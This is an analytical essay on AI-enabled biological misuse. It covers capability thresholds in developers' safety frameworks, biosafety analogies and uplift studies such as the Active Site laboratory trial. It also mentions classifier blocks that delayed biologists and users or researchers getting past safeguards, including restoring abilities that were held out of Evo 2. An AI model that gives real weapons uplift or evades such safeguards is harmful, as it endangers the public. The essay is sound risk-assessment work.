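In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink distinguished the risks of language models from those of biological design tools, a distinction that much later work uses. Language models, such as those behind chatbots, could help more people do what experts can already do. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, that predict or design biological molecules or organisms. They could help skilled people make something worse than any known agent. For example, if 100 people could each cause an outbreak that killed 1,000, a language model might raise the number of people able to cause one to 1,000, while a design tool might raise the deaths per outbreak to 100,000.

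The two therefore need different threat models, which describe who might cause harm, by what general route, and what stands in the way. For a language model, the usual actor is a beginner and the barrier is missing knowledge. The company that runs the model can see the conversation and refuse to continue it. For a design tool, the actor is a trained scientist, since a beginner would hardly know what to do with a protein sequence, and the barrier is the difficulty of the science. Often anyone can download the tool, so no company can see how it is used or refuse a request.

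RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compiled an index of such tools. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, the analysts found 1,107 tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those 57, 82.5 per cent had at least one open-source component. Of the ones classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open, which could mean as few as eight tools out of thirteen. The analysts found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it, so developers did not seem to be restricting the more worrying tools.

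A design tool can't refuse requests in conversation as a chatbot can, so developers have tried other safeguards. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of the genomes used to train the model. A later study showed that other researchers could restore the missing ability, though only to a modest level. An open tool may therefore need controls at later stages, such as screening DNA orders.

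Sandbrink's distinction between language models and biological design tools is getting harder to apply because language models can now operate design tools. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, working by itself, designed proteins that worked as intended in laboratory tests. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra lists chatbots, AI agents and biological tools as separate kinds of system. Assessing an agent that runs a design tool for a beginner requires both threat models, since the agent could increase both the number of people able to cause harm and the harm each could do.

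### Actors, harms and triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has the levels High and Critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) uses "critical capability levels". Several frameworks group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN.

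Public bodies have been less specific. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (July 2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The American standards institute's NIST AI 800-1 (second draft, January 2025) is voluntary guidance on misuse. The most detailed test is in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, a team at Amazon and its partners.

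| Framework | Actor | Harm | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A known weapon with potential for catastrophic damage | The model can significantly help them make or obtain it and use it | Keep at least the current "ASL-3" protections |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | A novel weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 | The model can replace a world-leading specialist | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers |
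| OpenAI, High | Beginners with basic relevant training | A known biological or chemical threat | Meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021 | Adequate safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | A highly dangerous novel threat, or a regulated one made without human help | The model makes this possible | Halt development until OpenAI has set safeguards for this level |
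| Google DeepMind, first CBRN level | Actors with low to medium resources | Severe harm | Uplift that adds to expected harm in set scenarios | An approved safety case before general release |
| EU code | Malicious actors, not specified further | CBRN attacks or accidents | Risk levels that each company defines | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Whoever the developer identifies | Serious misuse | No fixed level | Manage the risk before release |
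| RAND and Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Users of biological tools | Biological misuse | A score for capability, considered with access and maturity | None binding |
| Gupta and colleagues | Someone with one relevant college course but no degree in the field | At least 100 casualties | Statistical tests | Add safeguards and test again before broad release |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

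Anthropic and OpenAI both divide the problem into beginners with known weapons and experts with novel ones, so findings under their lower thresholds are roughly comparable. The Amazon test by Gupta and colleagues is less comparable because, for biology, it excludes anyone with a degree in the subject, and biology graduates are the sort of people CB-1 is meant to cover. A model could pass the Amazon test and still cross CB-1, because a graduate may ask better questions than a student and notice more of the mistakes.

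The frameworks' thresholds for harm differ even more. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Rajneesh sect's *Salmonella* attack made 751 people ill. It would meet the Amazon team's minimum of 100 casualties if illness counts as a casualty, but not OpenAI's definition. The anthrax letters of 2001 would meet neither threshold.

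Of these triggers, only the Amazon team's includes numerical thresholds. Experts score attack plans that people wrote with and without the model. On at least one measure, scores must be higher with the model by a statistically significant amount equal to at least 10 per cent of that measure's range. This increase must appear both when people plan from scratch and when they revise an existing plan. Three further criteria concern the quality of the model's instruction and how likely the plans are to work.

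A rule like this is hard to reinterpret after the results are in, which is an advantage over "significantly help". But it can miss the changes that matter most. If a model raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 1 to 9 per cent, the increase would be less than the required ten points, even though attacks would succeed nine times as often. In the team's study, the lowest average rating of that chance for biological plans written with the model was 2.6 per cent, so that rating could not have risen by ten points. Other measures, such as the accuracy of each step, could still have triggered the rule. For unlikely events, the ratio between the two chances would be a better test than the difference.

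The companies' responses differ most at the upper level. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt in development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model reaches CB-2 make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This would probably require security that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation unilaterally, and plans to extend existing protections to more uses and brief policymakers. It makes firm promises to delay a model only if the model is "highly capable", a class it ties to the automation of research rather than to biology. Crossing CB-2 would therefore not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

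The EU code is unusual because it covers accidents as well as attacks. If a model's bad advice led an honest laboratory to release a pathogen, that would fall within the code's list of risks but outside every OpenAI and Anthropic biological threshold in the table. However, the code's safety chapter applies only to general-purpose models with what the AI Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters and trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per letter, its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of that limit, and a genome model isn't general-purpose. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a fairly small model can be enough for specialised biological design. Computing power is therefore a poor way to decide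 which design tools the rules should cover. An index that looks at what each tool does is better suited to them, even if nobody has to act on its scores.

### Findings in 2025 and 2026

Companies use the system card or risk report that accompanies a model to announce whether it has reached a threshold. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of these findings and presents a test of which biological questions models refuse.

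| Date | Model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out the lower threshold and applied its ASL-3 safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treated it as High, as a precaution |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind's alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI kept the classification High |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Safeguards equivalent to ASL-3; CB-2 not reached |
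| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1; CB-2 not reached |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 reached; CB-2 not reached |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 not reached |

Several of these findings are weaker than they sound. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a beginner cause severe biological harm. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic likewise said it could not rule out that ability. For Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. A headline that a model "can help make bioweapons" presents a precaution taken under uncertainty as a confirmed ability.

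Google DeepMind takes a more graduated approach to caution, setting an alert threshold below the critical level so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches that level. The announcement for a weaker model can omit the thresholds' terms. In June 2026, Anthropic described the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5 as limited, though uncertain, for people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons.

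Every Claude model in the table since May 2026 has stayed below CB-2, but it isn't clear what result would put one above it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but asks what higher score would have changed it. He worries that a series of modest improvements could take models past an important point without anyone noticing. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls for new tests developed with outsiders and for independent assessments of the risk. Anthropic concedes part of the criticism, acknowledging in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

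Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 threshold in May 2026 to match the threat it had in mind more closely. The new wording may well be better, but a company needs outside reviewers more when it redefines a threshold that its models are approaching. The policy provides for external review of risk reports, and reviewers may publish their disagreements.

### What Anthropic borrowed from biosafety

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, described its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as loosely modelled on biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the language models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute, the company committed to pausing development and deployment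 if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

ASLs have since developed surprisingly like biosafety levels. At first an ASL could describe either a model or the safeguards around it, much as people had confused an agent's risk group with the laboratory's biosafety level. In October 2024 Anthropic began using capability thresholds to describe models and ASLs to describe safeguards, as *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* explains. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the company could deploy a model with ASL-2 safeguards if it was far enough below the thresholds, or with ASL-3 safeguards if it had passed a threshold.

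In February 2026 Anthropic stopped defining future levels, much as WHO had loosened its fixed scheme in 2020. Anthropic now uses the ASLs only to name safeguards it already has. For more capable models, it wants developers to argue that the risk is low, because it found lists of required controls too rigid. The change shares a drawback with WHO's, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, as Anthropic acknowledges.

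Anthropic also revised its commitment to pause. It argues that if one developer stopped while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise them.

A laboratory can't easily use this argument, because stopping work on a virus ends the risk of an accident there, whereas a developer that stops may just send its users to a competitor. This difference depends on the competitor having an equally capable model. When a developer is well ahead, its users have no equivalent model to switch to, so the case for pausing is as strong as it is for a laboratory. The 2026 policy partly reflects this, because one of its promises to delay applies when Anthropic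 has a significant lead.

AI frameworks resemble biosafety levels in some ways. In both, greater hazards require stronger containment, and people are meant to choose that containment before the work begins. Stolen model weights also resemble an escaped virus, because copies can spread beyond anyone's control.

The analogy is weaker in other respects because biosafety levels were designed to prevent accidents. A ventilated cabinet protects people who want to be protected, whereas a classifier has to stop people who are trying to get past it and will change their approach if it blocks them. A laboratory also keeps its biological agents inside, while an AI company sells access to its models. The company is more like a DNA supplier, which has to serve thousands of honest customers while checking each order for the rare dangerous one.

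Microbiologists could also learn how dangerous each agent was from decades of recorded infections. AI developers have to judge a capability before it has hurt anyone. Guerra points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that nobody can test such a capability fully, because that would mean letting someone build a weapon.

Laboratories learned to take insiders seriously after the anthrax letters. How far an AI framework protects against them depends on its threat model. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must protect against. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. This is plausible when the concern is beginners. It is less convincing for CB-2, where one capable team with stolen weights could be enough,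 so Anthropic recommends higher security at that threshold.

Companies are also borrowing from laboratories more directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at an event in June 2026 that pharmaceutical companies have protocols for handling dangerous material and that AI companies could "piggyback" on them, The Irish Times reports. The idea is to give verified scientists fuller access than the public. This makes good use of existing checks, but many of those protocols are designed to prevent accidents, and a scientist who handles samples safely may still intend harm. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Background checks and limits on each project would address deliberate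 misuse better than training in how to use a biosafety cabinet.

### Whether thresholds ignore likelihood

A capability threshold describes what a model could help someone do, not how likely anyone is to try, so critics can object that it measures hazard rather than risk. Suppose ten people a year want to carry out an attack and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of success. A model that doubles the chance to 1 per cent adds one successful attack every 20 years. With 1,000 such people a year, the same model adds five every year. The uplift is the same in both cases, so the finding under any of the thresholds would also be the same.

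WHO lets laboratories make the same omission when they assess deliberate threats, because intentions are hard to see and attacks are rare. An AI developer knows even less than a laboratory director about the people it serves, so it has at least as strong a reason for the omission.

But WHO's reasons apply mainly to one part of the likelihood, how many people try, and less to how often they succeed. Experiments can provide some evidence on the success rate, at least for separate steps, and a model changes that rate more directly than it changes the number of attempts. Anthropic's recommended standard already refers to success, because its test is whether users become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Google DeepMind's level refers to expected harm, which requires some estimate of both attempts and success.

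A developer can also avoid estimating the number of attackers by using a ratio, as Gryphon did for modified viruses:

change in risk = (n₂ × p₂ × d₂) / (n₁ × p₁ × d₁)

Here n is the number of people who try, p is their chance of success and d is the number of deaths if they succeed. The subscript 2 marks values with the model, and 1 marks values with the baseline. If the model changes only the chance of success, n and d cancel out, and the change in risk is p₂ / p₁. This shortcut fails if the model also encourages more people to try, perhaps because the task no longer looks hopeless. It also fails for a design tool that makes the agent deadlier, because d₂ is then larger than d₁.

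A ratio isn't enough to decide how much inconvenience the safeguards are worth. WHO's permission to leave out likelihood suits a laboratory deciding which freezer to lock, because a lock costs little and delays few people. An AI company's classifiers, however, can delay biologists all over the world. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology. With Fable 5.2 it cut them by about another 40 per cent compared with Fable 5.1, and Help Net Security reports the company's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before. If the claim is right, many of the earlier blocks delayed researchers without making anyone safer. To judge whether the remaining blocks are worth the inconvenience, a company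 needs at least a rough idea of how many attackers there are to stop.

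## What tests of AI models show about biological risk

Researchers can't let anyone attempt a biological attack with an AI model's help, so they test something safer and infer the danger from the result. These tests have limits similar to those of a written driving test, which can show that a candidate knows the rules of the road but not that they can park.

The tests range from quizzes to computer tasks to laboratory work with harmless material. The laboratory studies most closely resemble what someone would do to cause real harm, but they take so long that newer models are usually available before the results come out. None of the studies below had anyone obtain or release dangerous material.

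### What models know

SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed the best-known quiz, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its questions are about troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed and what to change. According to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a May 2026 Hindustan Times article, the test has 322 questions. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the parts they took. The latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent, about as well as teams of top virologists.

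The experts' score looks poor partly because the marking is strict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones and none of the false ones. (LLM stands for large language model.) Someone with a 75 per cent chance of judging each statement correctly, independently of the others, will get a five-statement question entirely right only 24 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per statement, that rises to 59 per cent. The models did outperform the experts, but their lead per statement is smaller than the total scores suggest.

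Scores in different reports may not be comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model called Beam, says the full VCT has 279 questions but uses only the 107 that don't need images. Experts scored 21.1 per cent on those. The report also notes that the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures practical knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need.

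A low score on such a test is more informative than a high one. A model that can't explain why a routine experiment failed is unlikely to be much help with a dangerous one, but a model that scores well may still be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti writes that companies could use biology tests to help rule out risks as long as models did worse than experts. The tests stopped serving this purpose in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

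### What people can do at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use the models' knowledge. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments, and worked on problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background answered quiz questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with several AI models. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and each typically did one coding task under one of these two conditions.

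Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On the VCT they scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for novices without AI and 22.2 per cent for experts using only the internet. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of being right, meaning successes divided by failures. Novices without AI were right about 5 per cent of the time, or once for every 19 failures. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18 per cent for novices with AI, which is still a large improvement but 3.6 times as high, not 4.16.

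Novices improved with AI on every set except a long virology design problem, on which they scored 53 per cent with AI and 58 per cent without. Everyone working on that problem had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this left the AI models with less to add, because participants had to read the paper rather than search for information. If they are right, much of the uplift on computer-based tasks comes from help with finding information.

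Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49 per cent and the assisted novices 25 per cent. The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 per cent of the time with AI and 35 per cent without it.

The study's result on safeguards is weaker than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. According to the body of the paper, these participants gave no indication of difficulty, which could simply mean that they didn't mention any. The VCT also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so its questions would have been less likely to trigger the safeguards.

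Tests of attack planning measure something closer to real harm than tests of virology knowledge do. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon had novices write attack plans with and without a model, and confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, not biological ones. They counted uplift as material only if scores rose by at least a tenth of the scale, so they could have missed a smaller effect for biological weapons.

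Trained people may gain more from AI models. Hindustan Times reports that in Anthropic's tests, biologists with doctorates who used the company's models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than colleagues who used only the internet. Yet every protocol contained errors that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas instead of suggesting alternatives. An expert might catch such mistakes before starting or after a first failure, but a written test doesn't show whether they would.

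### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied the question in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half came from scientific fields related to biology, so not all were new to the subject.

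The researchers assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots. Over eight weeks, each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a BSL-2 laboratory. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions and didn't say which materials to use. The chatbots ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, so a poor result couldn't be due to blocked answers. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

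The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they modelled the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) |

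Nine successes are too few to estimate the ratio between the groups' success rates precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the chatbots could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Active Site warns in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. If the chatbots had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

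The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points. By a standard method for comparing two proportions, the 95 per cent interval runs from about ten points worse with chatbots to about seven points better. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent would succeed with the internet alone and 27 per cent with chatbots, a difference of 15 points. The trial is strong evidence against a gain that large, but it can't rule out the predicted ratio of 2.25.

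Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks, including two simpler or supporting ones. They hadn't planned this analysis before the trial. They estimated that chatbots multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, and their statistical model gives a 95 per cent probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the model gives a probability of about 85 per cent that there is some benefit.

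Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The chatbot group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and it finished growing cells about six days sooner. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might well finish in sixteen, and a real attacker would not face the study's deadline.

Both groups of participants named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, those with chatbots came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Participants who used the chatbots most did no better at growing cells than those who used them little.

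The laboratory work was also easier than real life in some ways. Participants didn't have to buy equipment, find materials or set up a workplace, and they did each task separately rather than carrying their own product from one to the next. But the trial may understate what AI can do. Righetti, one of its senior authors, notes that 40 per cent of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture, though a picture of a failed experiment might have helped the model to diagnose it. Other people might also eventually build tools that make a model easier for beginners to use.

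### Bad hands or bad advice

A natural explanation for the result is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Better chatbots would help little if that was the main obstacle, but they might help a good deal if the ones tested gave bad advice.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked for the reasons in the participants' conversations and notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, which requires a correct plan on paper before any work at the bench. Of the 77 people with chatbots, 60 requested materials for the task. In the original trial, 56 of them were counted as requesting the right materials, but only 12 went on to succeed. On those figures, about four in five people with a good plan failed at the bench.

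According to the notebooks, many people had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Others had the right materials but an unsuitable method. In their last attempt, only 29 people used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. Bad planning therefore stopped more people than the original count suggested.

Better advice would not necessarily have brought everyone up to 41 per cent, because the 29 may have been more careful or more able than the rest, and so more likely to succeed at the bench as well. If all 60 had succeeded at that rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, which is probably close to the most that correct planning could have achieved. Seventeen of the 29 failed even with a workable plan, so practical skill mattered too.

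Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. These improvements are a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models in this task, but no one has tested those models with the same novices in the same laboratory. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

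SecureBio's scientists have also criticised relying on inexperience in general as a safeguard. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that “tacit knowledge” covers any know-how at all, including foundational skills that people can learn. The cell results partly support this, since more than half of the novices without chatbots managed a task that the researchers had expected to depend on years of mentoring. But more than nine in ten participants in both groups failed to complete all three core tasks, which supports the opposite view. Both views can be right if single skills are easier to learn than a long sequence of them.

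*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports a smaller laboratory study. The researchers asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five used only the internet, and the other five also used OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the AI group succeeded.

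If the AI made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about 26 per cent of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck. The paper gives the internet group's total after two attempts as three out of five, but it reports one success on each attempt, which makes two. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and don't claim statistical significance. The study's observations of how people go wrong are more useful than its success counts. For example, an earlier version of the chatbot kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button.

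In a September 2026 review of the field, Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed and suggest that uplift may depend on how much the user already knows. The two laboratory studies can't show whether it does, because all their participants were novices.

### What forecasters expect

Laboratory trials measure whether people complete tasks, so estimating the chance of an attack from their results requires judgement. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median specialist put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models reached several specified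 abilities.

One of those abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which models seem to have done since. But the higher estimate assumed several abilities together, so it doesn't follow that the specialists now put the risk at 1.5 per cent. AI may not account for the whole increase either, because a specialist who imagines a world with such capable models may also imagine cheaper equipment and more people trained to use it.

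The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters to predict the results of the Active Site trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the general forecasters did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved closer together. This agreement is only limited evidence that the estimates are right, because the participants had also seen one another's forecasts.

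The forecasters also said that if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely. The second increase could be smaller because only part of the risk comes from people like the trial's participants. If their share is a quarter, and the rest comes from states, experts and accidents, which the trial didn't test, then a fivefold increase in that quarter doubles the total risk (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). The forecasters may have had other reasons, such as doubts about whether success in a trial carries over to an attack.

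GovAI's report *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* links test results to risk more explicitly, using past cases, expert estimates and comparisons with similar events. Its author considers a scenario in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. The author equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

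In the Active Site trial, the chatbot group did about 13 points better at growing cells but no better at completing all three core tasks. The upper end of the interval for all three tasks was a gain of about seven points. The result for all three tasks is some evidence that mid-2025 models had not brought about this scenario, but most participants had not yet graduated, and the virus they made was harmless.

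### From uplift to risk

A simpler calculation shows why people can draw such different conclusions from the same trial. Suppose that an attack has five stages (intent, knowledge, material, production and release) and that AI multiplies the chance of passing each one by the trial's rounded figure of 1.4:

1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4

Together, the modest improvements at each stage produce a fivefold increase in successful attacks. That figure uses the middle of the trial's interval, and using the two ends instead gives a very wide range.

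| Ratio at every stage | Change in the chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.2 times |
| 1.4 | 5.4 times |
| 2.62 | 123 times |

The figures 0.2 and 123 come from assuming that AI has its least favourable or most favourable effect at all five stages at once. They are not a confidence interval for the risk of an attack. The calculation would be right only if one unknown ratio applied at every stage, so that an error about production meant the same error about release. If the five ratios varied independently, high ones would partly offset low ones, and the same method would give a range of roughly 1.3 to 22. This narrower range isn't reliable either, because it comes from using one uncertain finding as if it were the results of five separate studies.

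The calculation fails even on the trial's own tasks. Cubing 1.42 predicts that chatbots would make novices 2.9 times as likely to complete all three core tasks. The trial's statistical model, which allows for differences between people and tasks, estimates a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The observed ratio was 0.79. One reason for the gap is that the people who pass a later task are mostly the able ones who passed the earlier tasks, and they may need less help.

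The trial also did not measure intent or include release, and it supplied the material. In the invented chain used earlier to assess deliberate misuse, someone who already had the intent had a 0.5 per cent chance of success. If AI helped only with knowledge and production, the chance would become 0.5 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 0.98 per cent. Roughly doubling the chance is serious, though much less so than a fivefold increase.

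Finally, no chance can exceed 100 per cent. The invented chain has a 50 per cent chance at the knowledge stage, which a ratio of 2.62 would raise to 131 per cent. If every stage is capped at 100 per cent, the most favourable case for the attacker is an increase of about 27 times, not 123. The multiplication can therefore show how small effects could build up, but it can't turn the trial into an estimate of risk.

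### Acting on what nobody can rule out

Developers have applied stronger safeguards to several models because they couldn't rule out serious uplift. The best argument for doing this is that waiting for proof takes too long. Righetti writes that four new leading models came out while he and his colleagues ran their trial, and that safeguards probably take teams of engineers months to build. A company that waited for proof would be choosing safeguards for a new model based on evidence about an older one, and would have none ready if that evidence showed serious uplift.

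Leaving out a needed safeguard is also a worse error than adding an unnecessary one, because it might contribute to an irreversible epidemic, while an unnecessary safeguard delays honest biologists and the company can loosen it later. In an essay quoted by Transformer, Dario Amodei of Anthropic worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it. By August 2026, Anthropic had gone further than saying it couldn't rule out a danger, and said that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, Hindustan Times reports.

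The phrase "cannot rule out" may never stop applying. By the usual formula, a trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. A smaller trial that finds no effect will always leave room for worry. Righetti accepts part of this point, since he wants companies to think in advance about which results would lead them to put safeguards in place. It would also make sense for them to say which results would lead them to relax.

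Sceptics can point to the largest laboratory trial, which found no significant effect on its main outcome, even with the classifiers off. This surprised most of the experts who had made predictions. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the chatbots often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong", and that the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that someone who needs a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, adds that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells.

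Biological attacks are rare even though many people have advanced training in biology. Transformer notes that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the worst biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters, killed five people. Steph Batalis of CSET concludes that having the skill doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use it. If hardly any of the people who could attack want to, giving more people the ability may add less risk than it seems. But people who gain the ability from a chatbot may not resemble those who earned a doctorate. Someone who has trained for years has a career to lose, and AI might help people who have no such reason to hold back.

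*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) traces some of the government attention on AI biorisk to a burst of media reports, many featuring heads of think tanks and AI companies. That was a fair warning when hardly anyone had run a controlled experiment. It carries less weight now, but it still applies to headlines that present a quiz score as the ability to make a weapon.

The evidence so far supports the sceptics on mid-2025 chatbots, which gave novices at most modest help in the laboratory. Most novices failed with or without a chatbot. But the sceptics' case depends heavily on the user being a novice and the model giving bad advice. Trained biologists can recognise more of the bad advice, and newer models seem to give less of it. Precautions for current models are therefore reasonable, as long as developers present them as precautions, not as proof that the danger exists.

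### Who does the testing

Much of the evidence comes from companies that test their own models. They have the best access, including to versions without safeguards, but they decide what to publish and have products to sell. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs its own tests. In December 2025 it reported that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria, though this doesn't show what a reader could do with those protocols.

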